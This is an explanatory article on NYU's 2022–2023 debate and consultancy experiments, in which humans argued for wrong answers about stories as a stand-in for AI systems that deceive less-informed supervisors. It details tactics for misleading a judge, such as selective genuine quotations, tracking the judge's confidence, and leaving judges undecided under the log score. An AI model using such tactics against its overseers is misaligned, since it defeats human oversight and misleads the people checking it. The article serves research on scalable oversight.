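# Human experts in the deceptive role in reading-comprehension debate experiments

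## Why did researchers have people argue for wrong answers?

In 2022 and 2023, researchers at New York University (NYU) ran experiments in which people argued for wrong answers to questions about short stories. Usually a second person defended the right answer. A third person, the judge, chose between the two answers without having read the story, or after only a brief look at it. The experiments were part of research on AI safety. The people arguing for wrong answers (the deceivers) stood in for a future AI system that knows more than its supervisors and misleads them. The researchers wanted to know whether a judge who knows less than the deceiver can still identify the right answer.

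The experiments respond to a worry about how developers train language models, the programs that produce text in answer to a user's requests. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The method works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters can't, training rewards the model for sounding truthful, whether or not it is. They see an early form of this in sycophancy, the tendency of models to echo the opinions of the person they are talking to.

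Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Samuel Bowman, whose NYU group ran the story experiments, gave an example in a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. A model might one day combine more information than any person could and suggest molecules for a drug against a new disease. If nobody can tell why the model suggested them, or whether its suggestions are reliable, they are close to useless.

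### The debate proposal

One proposed solution is to have a second system attack the first one's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI agents see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

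"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the idea with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents identify the one consideration that decides the choice, so the judge doesn't have to survey every possible destination.

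Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computing power problems require. They replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If one agent supplies an argument x and H checks it, H can settle whether some argument passes the check, written ∃x H(q, x). Problems of this form make up the class NP. If an opponent then replies with y, H can settle whether some argument survives every reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

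For example, suppose an agent states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and the judge can't check them all. The agent must also state how many are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false. The opponent names that half, and the agent has to split it again. This continues until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test to expose the false claim.

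That argument assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes at the last step. For human judges, the proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say this is an empirical matter and may hold in some settings and fail in others. For instance, a judge may already believe the false statement or may not be able to follow the refutation. There are also theoretical gaps. One was that the original framework relied on an honest side able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) repaired in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The wider question was still open in the autumn of 2026, when *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) appeared.

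The 2018 proposal doesn't require anyone to lie. Both agents choose their own answers, may choose the same one, and would ideally learn that telling the truth is the best way to win. For experiments, however, Irving and colleagues recommended naming one side the liar in advance. They reasoned that if the honest side wins against any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would end up honest. They added that people may tell the truth simply because they prefer to, so experiments with human debaters won't test this claim unless the rules force one side to lie.

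The word "any" matters because an experiment can only include the liars whom the researchers managed to recruit or build, and defeating a weak liar is poor evidence that a skilled one would also lose.

Irving and colleagues tried two small versions of debate. In the first, both debaters were programs that saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, also a program, saw only six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. The honest side won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to commit to a particular false digit at the start, and 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. The NYU experiments also required the deceiver to argue for a single wrong answer. In the second version, people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult against an opponent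 who knew how to play, but the games were informal and they give no win rates.

### Testing oversight before the systems exist

An AI system that broadly exceeds human ability would be a strange choice for a first experiment, even if one were available, because nobody could mark its answers. Bowman and colleagues avoided this problem by using sandwiching, an approach Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another group, the experts. The less capable group tries to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help. The experts check how well the group did only after it has finished.

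Cotra's example was getting medical advice from a language model. The model has absorbed more medical text than any one clinician, including a good deal that is outdated or debunked. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only sound advice from it, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. They would be in roughly the position everyone would be in with a more capable system, except that doctors could catch the errors before anyone came to harm.

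Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version that used known correct answers in place of experts. One of their two tasks used questions about stories of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question and could chat with an AI assistant that had the whole story. Working alone, they got 48.6% of the questions right. The assistant alone got 59.2%, or 66.9% with more elaborate prompting, and participants working with the assistant got 76.8%. The particip­ants' scores come from only four people. A fifth scored 89% without any help, apparently because of a gift for speed-reading, and was excluded because the experiment needed non-experts who couldn't do the task unaided.

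The result is encouraging about help from an unreliable assistant, but it provides little evidence about deception, because the assistant was trying to be helpful. It made mistakes, and participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident, but nothing in the set-up rewarded it for getting them to believe a particular falsehood. One of the participants' best tactics was to ask for a quotation from the story that contained the answer. That works with a cooperative assistant, but someone who wants the judge to choose wrongly can supply a genuine quotation and leave out the sentence that follows it. On the other task, which used exam questions, participants found that the assistant gave way when they corrected it, sometimes even when they were the ones who had misunderstood, which a committed deceiver would be unlikely to do. Bowman and colleagues noted that debate is a harder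 test, because it pressures even a normally helpful model to present the most compelling case for a wrong answer.

### Why the deceivers were people

The researchers had people rather than language models argue for wrong answers because models of the time could barely follow the stories. In his 2023 talk, Bowman said his group started with people because language models "weren't quite reliable enough to be interesting" as debaters. A debater who misunderstands a story can't defend the right answer or judge which true passages will mislead a reader, so seeing through that debater's arguments is an easy test for a judge.

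Another difficulty Michael and colleagues mention is that training AI assistants to be helpful and honest may make them weak liars. A model that argues badly for a false answer may therefore lack the ability to argue better, or may have the ability but fail to use it when told to.

People who had read the story carefully had neither problem to the same degree. Michael and colleagues describe their debaters as a proxy for powerful future AI systems and their design as a variant of sandwiching, with people in place of the model. This follows a 2018 suggestion by Irving and colleagues to give debaters information that the judge lacks, since debaters who think better than the judge are hard to find. The deceivers in these experiments therefore knew more than the judge about one story, but there is no reason to suppose that they reasoned better.

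After Bowman's talk, an audience member objected that people seeking the truth rarely ask anyone to defend a view they don't hold, and suggested peer review as a better model, with authors who believe their claims and reviewers who probe them. Bowman answered that such arrangements work because we can be fairly confident that people who want to argue for a claim believe it, and he did not want to assume this of an AI system. He thought the situation was closer to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect and courts use adversarial argument.

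### The stories and the questions

The debate experiments needed questions that a careful reader could answer but a hurried one would find hard. The NYU researchers already had these in *QuALITY*, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had built to test how well models understand long texts. They hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write questions with four possible answers.

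Two groups of readers then tried the questions. One group had 40 seconds to search or skim the text and 5 more seconds to answer, while the other had no time limit. Pang and colleagues classed a question as hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong but the untimed readers agreed on an answer and found the question unambiguous. About half of the questions met this standard, and the writers earned a bonus for each one. When new untimed readers answered a sample of the hard questions, their majority choice was correct 89.1% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the whole dataset. The best model that Pang and colleagues tested in 2021 scored 55.4% on the whole dataset, where guessing would score 25%.

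A debate between two people needs only two answers, so the experimenters kept the correct one and chose a rival from the three wrong ones. The untimed readers had voted on which wrong option was the best distractor, and Michael and colleagues used the one with the most votes. A year earlier, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had paid freelance writers to argue both sides for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They also accepted a wrong option if at least three of five hurried readers had chosen it. The deceiver therefore argued for the most defensible wrong answer available. Michael and colleagues also dropped questions that a reader could settle from a sentence or two, since the honest side could have won those with a single quotation.

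Most of the texts are science fiction stories, and Michael and colleagues used only those. A judge might already know the answer to a question about history or medicine, and the experimenters then couldn't tell whether the debate had helped. But a judge who hasn't read an obscure magazine story won't know why a character in it did something. The judges' estimates support this, since in 91% of the debates they put the chance of either answer being right between 45% and 55% before any argument began. The stories are freely available on the web, so the judges had to work without internet access. As Michael and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't show how debate affects judges who start with firm opinions.

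### Debate and consultancy

The expertise gap is what the debaters know and the judge doesn't, which here is the text of the story. In an invented example, a lighthouse keeper puts out her lamp, and the question is why. One debater writes, "She was saving oil. The night before, she counts only three cans." The other writes, "Three cans last her a month, and she wanted the smugglers' boat to miss the harbour."

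Suppose the answer about the smugglers is correct. The second debater is then the honest debater and the first is the dishonest debater, even though the keeper really does count three cans. The labels depend only on which answer each person has to defend, so an honest debater may still make a mistake or even say something untrue. The judge can't tell at first whom to believe, but she has learned from the exchange to ask how long three cans last.

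Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, a protocol that has no second debater. The judge questions a single informed person, the consultant, who argues for the correct answer half of the time and for the wrong one the other half. The judge doesn't know which. She has to think of the right questions herself, and the only person who can answer them may have reason to hide the evidence she needs. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one person also has to assess a single better-informed source with nobody there to contradict it.

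## What happened when freelance writers were paid to mislead?

The NYU group first paid freelance writers to argue for wrong answers in two studies from 2022. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had defended. Their arguments did not help judges pick the right answer in either study.

*A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) explains that the aim was to get reliable answers about a story without anyone taking the time to read it.

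### One argument for each answer

For the single-turn study, which appeared in April 2022, Parrish and colleagues advertised on Upwork, a freelancing platform, and received 112 applications. Twenty-four applicants completed a paid trial in which they read a story and wrote ten arguments about it. Two of the researchers scored the arguments, partly on how convincing they were and how useful their quotations were, and hired the 14 best writers.

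Each writer read a whole story and then defended one of two answers to each of about 14 questions. Roughly half the time, the assigned answer was wrong. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long, or about 85 words, and came with one to three snippets, passages of up to 250 characters copied from the story. The writers worked independently, so no argument responded to the opposing one.

One question asked what showed that Si, a space pilot, was humble. The correct answer was that he didn't realise people in a smart bar would treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer who had to defend the wrong answer argued that Si cared nothing for symbols of prestige and wanted only enough money to live on. One of the snippets was a real line from the story about how Si would have preferred a more tangible reward than the watch.

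The researchers didn't tell the writers which answer was correct. Someone who has just read the story can usually work it out, but a writer who mistook the wrong answer for the right one would have earned the same bonus. Some writers who argued for a wrong answer may therefore have believed it.

The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked, then start a timer that gave them 90 seconds with the rest of the material. In one condition they saw only the story. In another they also saw the snippets for both answers, and could click on a snippet to jump to its place in the story. The full condition added the two arguments. Workers rotated through the conditions and never judged the same question twice. They earned 15 cents a task and another 40 cents for a correct answer, which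 discouraged guessing.

Parrish and colleagues don't report overall accuracy for each condition, but they split the results by whether the wrong answer had fooled most hurried readers, won the careful readers' vote for best distractor, or both. About half of the wrong answers met both criteria.

| Why the researchers chose the wrong answer | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
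|---|---|---|---|
| It met both tests | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| It fooled hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers voted for it only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 3.8 to 9.8 percentage points. Adding the arguments then lowered it by 1.6 to 4.6 points. The largest loss came on the wrong answers that only careful readers had singled out. Parrish and colleagues doubt that these answers were the easiest for the deceivers to defend, because judges also did worse on those questions when they saw no arguments.

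It is a little surprising that the snippets helped at all, since deceivers had chosen half of them. One likely reason is that judges could click on a misleading quotation and read the sentences around it. Deceivers could still waste judges' time with irrelevant passages.

The judges may have paid little attention to the arguments. They spent a median of 54 seconds when they saw only the story and snippets, and 57 seconds when they also saw the arguments. Two arguments of the maximum length total about 170 words, which would take most people about 40 seconds to read, so the judges must have skipped some of the text or spent less time on the story and snippets. When Parrish and colleagues surveyed 91 of the judges afterwards, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Judges who reported reading the arguments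 were not significantly more accurate than those who reported ignoring them.

Judges responded to superficial features that a deceiver can add as easily as an honest writer can. Compared with judges who saw only the story, those who saw everything were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for each extra snippet that supported it, and about 1 point more likely for every ten extra words of argument.

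### A round of counter-arguments

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, October 2022) tested whether the earlier arguments had failed to help because nobody had replied to the misleading ones. The team added a round of rebuttals to the existing arguments, again hiring writers through Upwork (ten according to the main text, twelve according to an appendix). Each writer read the story and both original arguments, then attacked one of them. Writers who attacked the argument for the correct answer were in the deceptive role.

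This time the judges were also freelancers, the best 16 of the 32 the researchers tried out. For each question, a judge decided once based on the original material and again after seeing the counter-arguments and their snippets. Judges had up to five minutes for each decision, with the story available throughout. In a comparison condition, judges saw the snippets from each round without the arguments.

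Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. Under the simple payment scheme, a judge gained 60 cents for a fully confident correct answer, lost 60 cents for a fully confident wrong one and received 15 cents for abstaining. Abstaining was the best choice for anyone less than about 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, so the researchers raised that threshold to 75% in a stricter scheme.

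| Payment scheme | Decision | Judges saw the story and | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | First | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Simple | First | Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Simple | Second | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Simple | Second | Snippets, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strict | First | Snippets | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
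| Strict | First | Snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |
| Strict | Second | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strict | Second | Snippets, arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Under the simple scheme, judges who read the arguments were wrong slightly more often than those who didn't, and the counter-arguments hardly changed that. These judges were also more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. Under the strict scheme, all judges abstained more often. When they didn't abstain, about 82% of their first decisions were correct, whether or not they had read any arguments.

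None of these differences in accuracy was statistically significant when the researchers excluded abstentions. According to the paper's introduction, arguments made accuracy slightly worse under the simple scheme, but that difference was not significant either. The degrees of freedom for a related test of confidence imply that the study compared only 13 judges, so it could easily have missed a real effect of a few points in either direction.

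### What a successful deception paid

Writers in both studies received $18 per story, plus bonuses that favoured the deceiver because the wrong answer is harder to defend. In the single-turn study, a writer defending the correct answer earned 10 cents for each judge who chose it, while a writer defending an incorrect answer earned 50 cents. In the two-turn study, these bonuses rose to 20 and 75 cents, and the deceiver also earned 75 cents for each judge who abstained.

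Bonuses depended on pilot judges' answers, and neither paper breaks down pay by role, so these figures are only illustrative. In the single-turn study, five pilot judges assessed each question. If 70% chose correctly on average, an argument for the correct answer would earn 5 × 0.70 × $0.10 = $0.35, and one for the incorrect answer would earn 5 × 0.30 × $0.50 = $0.75. A writer who handled 14 questions, half in each role, would earn $7.70 in bonuses. The actual average was $7.43.

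The two-turn study used three pilot judges per question. Among the main judges who had read everything under the simple scheme, 72.2% were correct and 27.8% were wrong or abstained. If the pilot judges had done the same, the honest writer would have earned 3 × 0.722 × $0.20 = $0.43 per question and the deceiver 3 × 0.278 × $0.75 = $0.63. A writer who answered twelve questions, half in each role, would have earned about $6.35. Parrish and colleagues report an average of $7.20, which suggests that the pilot judges, half of whom didn't make the final selection, were wrong or abstained somewhat more often.

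By these estimates, the deceptive role paid better on average even though deceivers lost most of the time, so they had a reason to try. But bonuses made up less than a third of a writer's income, and writers received the $18 whether or not they persuaded anyone.

The two-turn study also paid deceivers as much when the judge abstained as when the judge chose the wrong answer, so a writer could earn the payment just by leaving the judge confused. For someone supervising an AI system, though, admitting uncertainty is much safer than accepting a falsehood. In the discussion under his post, Bowman wrote that one of his group's main questions was whether debate fails gracefully, so that every outcome is either correct or a draw.

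### Were the deceivers too weak?

To check the quality of the writing, four of the researchers reviewed every argument about four randomly chosen stories. Two of them scored each argument out of 10, based on whether they could think of a more convincing argument for the same answer. Because the two-turn study reused the original arguments, the ratings cover writers from both studies.

| | For the correct answer | For the incorrect answer |
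|---|---|---|
| Original arguments | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Counter-arguments | 7.9 | 7.1 |

The gaps are small, and two raters typically differed by 1.3 to 1.8 points on the same argument. Parrish and colleagues also suggest that the scoring may slightly disadvantage the deceivers, because there are more ways to mislead than to be accurate, and a rater who would have chosen a different lie might give the argument a lower score.

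These scores suggest that the deceivers tried about as hard as the honest writers. They are weaker evidence of skill, because the standard was whatever the rater could come up with. A rater who couldn't think of a better lie might give a mediocre one a high score.

Weak deceivers would be an odd explanation for the null results. If the arguments for the wrong answer had been weak, judges who read both sides should have been more accurate. They weren't, so either they took little notice of the arguments or the two sides roughly cancelled each other out. The survey and completion times in the single-turn study favour the first explanation, while the extra confident mistakes in the two-turn study hint at the second.

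Most of the judges who chose the deceivers' answer would probably have done so without seeing any arguments. In the two-turn study, 20.4% of first decisions under the simple scheme were wrong when judges saw the arguments, compared with 17.1% when they didn't. The difference of about three points is a net figure, since honest arguments may have helped some judges while deceptive ones misled others. Even the judges who saw no arguments saw the quotations that the deceivers had picked.

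### Why the arguments didn't help

Judges' accuracy could have improved a lot, since Bowman notes that readers with no time limit get about 90% of the questions right. Time pressure doesn't seem to explain the lack of improvement either. In pilot tests for the single-turn study, judges did about as well with 60 seconds as with 120, and the two-turn study allowed five minutes.

Some of the questions may have been poorly suited to debate. Parrish and colleagues reviewed the arguments and found that many questions had one clearly right answer, so the deceiver had to lie or take facts out of context. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were defensible to some degree. They suspected that these interpretive questions made debate especially difficult.

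Beth Barnes, who had run her own debate experiments on a short story, made the related point, in reply to Bowman, that people often can't say what in a text convinced them of an implication, so they can't defend their reading in a debate. But she guessed that the single-turn study had a simpler problem, too few rounds. Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate in 2018, strongly suspected that longer debates could handle these questions. If they couldn't, he wrote, that would significantly change his view of debate or of the nature of human reasoning.

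In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave these questions to judges again and found that debate helped the judges more than consultancy did. They offer three reasons why their result may have differed from the earlier ones.

The 2023 debates were longer than those in the two-turn study and continued until the judge chose to stop. Debaters always had to expect another reply, which should discourage them from lying. The two-turn study included rebuttals but barely tested this deterrent, because its opening arguments had been written for a study with no rebuttals and nobody replied to the counter-arguments.

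A later experiment with language models suggests that rebuttal may matter less than hearing both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested a format in which the judge read arguments for both answers but neither side saw the other's. This alone closed most of the accuracy gap between consultancy and debate. However, the judge was also a language model, and the debaters were small models that may not have been very good at rebuttal.

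**Judges could ask questions.** In 2022, judges couldn't ask about gaps they noticed in an argument. That probably made the arguments less useful, but judges can do well without asking questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate QuALITY questions for three rounds in front of human judges who couldn't see the story. Even when the judges couldn't ask questions, they chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

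In the 2022 experiment, judges could search the story themselves, so they had a source they trusted more than either writer. They may have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments. The results from Khan and colleagues fit this explanation, because their judges couldn't see the story and had only the debate to rely on.

But the 28-point gain in that experiment includes whatever the judges learned from quotations. In both 2022 studies, the judges who read no arguments still had the story and the quotations from both sides, so the comparison measured only what the writers' own words added. If debate helps mainly by bringing the right passages to the judge's attention, these studies would have found little effect from the arguments even if the debate as a whole was useful. The improvement from snippets in the single-turn study is consistent with this explanation.

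After the second null result, Bowman wrote that his group remained hopeful about debate in general, but no longer for these questions under such tight limits on time and discussion. The group returned to the task in a 2023 experiment that lengthened the exchange, allowed questions, hid the story, and replaced the freelancers with a group made up largely of competitive debaters. Because all of these changes were made together, the experiment can't show which one mattered most.

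## How did the 2023 experiment motivate skilled debaters to deceive?

In 2023, Michael and colleagues motivated debaters mainly through competition, whereas the 2022 studies had paid for each successful deception. Michael's team recruited people who were used to defending positions they hadn't chosen and ranked them on leaderboards, one of which covered only their results when arguing for wrong answers. Deceivers could also see the judge's current opinion throughout the debate, so they could tell whether an argument had worked.

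### The participants

All 19 participants worked for NYU while the experiment ran, from February to August 2023. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive experience. Julian Michael later said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the research group had hired half of the debate team. Six other participants were members of the research team, and three of them had also debated competitively for at least a year. The last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation.

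The same people served as debaters and judges. Usually two or three read a story and debated the questions about it, while the others judged. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, because they would have learned too much from the first debate. The judges therefore knew nothing about the story when a debate began. They did know a good deal about argument, and they had practice at defending wrong answers, which most people who rely on an AI system lack.

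The experiment included 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies. If half of the consultants were dishonest, participants took the deceptive role about 200 times, or between ten and eleven times each on average. The 14 freelancers in Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study wrote an average of about 105 arguments each for wrong answers in the released dataset, but they never had to defend a claim against an opponent.

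Including the researchers was a weakness because all six had co-written the paper, and they played deceivers and judges in a test of a method they hoped would work. The software hid participants' identities until they had filled in a form after the debate, which made it harder to go easy on a colleague, but a researcher could still have argued a little less hard for the wrong answer. There is no sign that anyone did, and most participants were students with less at stake.

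### How a debate worked

The software assigned the two answers to the debaters at random. The judge read the question and both answers, stated a probability for each, and could add any first thoughts. The debaters then wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the two debaters took turns until the judge decided to stop.

A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotes. The interface highlighted these quotes in yellow so that the judge knew they came word for word from the story. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal at most about 1.8% of a typical story in one round.

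The judge could also write up to 750 characters per turn to ask questions, explain how the debate looked so far, or tell a debater what still needed proving. Each turn, the judge gave both debaters an updated probability for each answer.

One debate concerned *The Cool War*, a story in which a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use them as a scapegoat for his own plans, but the dishonest debater argued that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge started at 50% for each answer and moved to 70% for the wrong one after the opening statements. The judge then asked the honest debater what an ambulance had to do with the plan, and asked the dishonest debater for a longer quotation. The judge's probability for the wrong answer fell to 40% after the next round and 1% after the following one. The judge explained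 that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story and that the dishonest debater hadn't disputed it. The interface helped by listing every quotation in story order. Michael and colleagues hand-picked this transcript as a case in which debate succeeded, so it shows how the format works but not how often dishonest debaters lost.

No one saw the correct answer until the judge had finished, so the debaters apparently had to work out from the story which of them was defending it, as the freelancers had in 2022.

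The judge saw the debaters' latest speeches only after both had submitted them. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so a judge who received each speech as it was submitted could have guessed from the delay who was lying.

### What the pilots changed

Several of these rules came from pilots in the autumn of 2022. The researchers first tried the format on themselves and then ran full trials with members of the debate team.

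The 2023 experiment used simultaneous opening speeches partly to put pressure on the deceiver. A deceiver who spoke second could have built a false account around what the honest debater had already said. Instead, the deceiver had to commit to an account that the honest debater's first quotation might contradict. The later speeches were sequential because the judge could follow the argument more easily when each debater answered the last point.

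In some early trials, the judge stayed silent and the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. Nobody cleared up the judges' basic confusions. Debaters couldn't tell whether they had refuted a point, and an opponent could bait them into arguing it again. Honest debaters also tended to stop too soon, which Michael and colleagues suggest was an example of the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining how someone without your information will understand your words. Letting the judge speak solved much of this for the honest side, but the deceiver also learned which doubts to work on.

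The original debate proposal called for judges to vote automatically against any debater they caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because an honest debater might misread the story and because a judge can't always tell whether a statement is a lie. Instead, they asked judges to estimate which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. Judges still usually turned sharply against a debater caught in an obvious lie, so lying remained risky.

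### The rules for a consultant

A consultancy also continued until the judge chose to stop. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's limits to 1,500 characters per turn, including up to 500 characters of quotes, so that one round of consultancy could give the judge as much text and evidence as one round of debate.

With no opponent, a dishonest consultant controlled everything the judge read. In a debate, the deceiver chose at most half of the quotations, and the honest debater could use the rest to supply what the deceiver had left out. A consultant was also the only speaker, so a slow reply might have aroused suspicion if the judge was online at the same time, although participants could take their turns whenever they liked.

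The researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, about four months into the experiment. By then, many participants had plenty of practice defending wrong answers in debates, but less practice defending them under a judge's questioning with no opponent present.

### Rankings, pay and feedback

The experiment had separate leaderboards for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters. Each ranked people by their average score in that role, and the researchers asked everyone to maximize their averages.

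Separate leaderboards meant that deceivers competed only against other deceivers. This made up for the difficulty of the deceptive role, as the larger bonuses had in 2022. The rankings used averages, so nobody could climb them by rushing through many debates.

Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour regardless of their scores. The incentives they describe for debaters are the leaderboard and the request to do well. The researchers had paid the freelancers by the story, so the freelancers could raise their hourly income by working faster. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, but it also means that a deceiver who stopped trying lost only a place in the rankings.

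Competitive debaters probably care about rankings more than most people do, and there is some evidence that they made an effort. Dishonest debaters spent longer on their speeches than honest ones, and the two sides together used an average of 1,319 of the 1,500 characters available per round. But the extra time may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the debaters' effort, and the character count doesn't separate honest from dishonest debaters. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have given up too easily.

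After every debate, the participants filled in a form. Debaters explained why they thought they had won or lost and rated both sides from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, use of the available evidence and response to the judge's concerns. Judges, who by then knew the answer, also rated the debaters and assessed their own reasoning. The researchers wanted participants to learn quickly because they hoped to approximate a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. A few hundred debates and consultancies is a small number for approximating such an equilibrium.

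The group also held regular feedback sessions about debates in which the judge had chosen the wrong answer, after everyone had finished with the story concerned. These sessions produced advice for judges and for deceivers, including how a dishonest consultant might respond to a request for evidence. They may have made a successful trick harder to repeat, because future judges heard about it, but they also taught it to the other deceivers. The sessions began when participants were already experienced at debating one another, and they mostly covered consultancy and AI debaters.

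### How the scores worked

The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p was the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t was the number of times the judge had chosen to continue. Each debater's score was log₂ of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's own answer. The highest possible debater score was 0, which a debater received only if the judge was certain of that debater's answer. A probability of 50% gave a score of −1, 25% gave −2, and the score fell without limit as the probability approached zero.

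This formula gives judges a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a judge is 70% sure of an answer. Before the penalty for extra rounds, reporting 70% gives an expected score of −0.88, while exaggerating to 90% lowers it to −1.10. The penalty doesn't affect this comparison because it is the same whatever the judge reports. In general, a judge who believes the probabilities q but reports p scores lower on average than if they had reported q, by Σ q log₂(q/p). This difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise.

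Only the final probabilities counted towards the score. Michael and colleagues argue that judges also had no reason to misreport their beliefs earlier in the debate. That seems slightly too strong, because a judge might have pretended to doubt a debater in order to get more evidence. But if most judges were candid, the deceiver could track how well the deception was working during the debate. The freelance writers learned how many judges had chosen their answer only after a whole round of work was over.

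The penalty of 0.05 per extra round, which the researchers chose after the pilots, discouraged judges from asking for quotation after quotation until they had seen most of the story. For a judge who is 90% confident, another round is worth the penalty if they expect it to raise their confidence to 92%, which improves the expected score from about −0.47 to −0.40. In practice, judges often stopped too early, perhaps because reading another round took effort that was not counted in the score.

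Debaters lost no points for longer debates, because Michael and colleagues didn't want a debater who expected to lose to make weaker arguments just to finish sooner. The logarithmic score also gave a deceiver who was losing badly a reason to keep arguing, since every doubling of the judge's probability for the deceiver's answer was worth one point. Raising it from 1% to 2% earned as much as raising it from 50% to 100%.

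The group had a similar reward in mind for AI systems. In the slides for *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman describes training AI debaters on the judge's confidence in their answer.

### Doubt paid better than a bold lie

The scoring formula also implies, though the experiment did not test this, that a deceiver can score much worse on average by telling a bold lie than by leaving the judge undecided. A deceiver who leaves the judge at 50% scores −1. Suppose a lie has an even chance of working. If it works, the judge ends up 99% sure of the wrong answer and the deceiver scores −0.01. If the honest debater exposes it, the judge ends up only 1% sure and the deceiver scores −6.64. The lie's average score is about −3.3, even though the average probability given to the wrong answer is still 50%.

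The bolder the lie, the more often it has to work before it beats leaving the judge undecided.

| Judge's belief in the wrong answer if the lie works | If it fails | Deceiver's score if it works | If it fails | Success rate needed to match a score of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | −0.74 | −1.32 | 55% |
| 75% | 25% | −0.42 | −2.00 | 63% |
| 90% | 10% | −0.15 | −3.32 | 73% |
| 99% | 1% | −0.01 | −6.64 | 85% |

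This result has a general version in Bayesian persuasion, the economic theory of how much information a sender should reveal to a receiver who updates beliefs rationally. *A Scalable Bayesian Persuasion Framework for Epidemic Containment on Heterogeneous Networks* (2022) explains that a sender does best by revealing nothing if its payoff is strictly concave in the receiver's belief, meaning that each further increase in belief is worth less than the one before. The logarithm is strictly concave. However, the theory fits a debate only loosely, because its sender commits to a policy in advance and has no opponent who can reveal what the sender withholds.

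Boldness is even less attractive against a well-calibrated judge, whose stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. When such a judge is 80% sure of an answer, that answer is correct four times out of five. The wrong answer therefore gets 20% in four cases and 80% in the fifth, so the deceiver's average score is −1.92. A deceiver facing a perfectly calibrated judge can't average better than −1, the score for leaving the judge undecided. Bold lies become worthwhile when judges are overconfident, as the judges in this experiment were when they claimed to be more than 90% sure.

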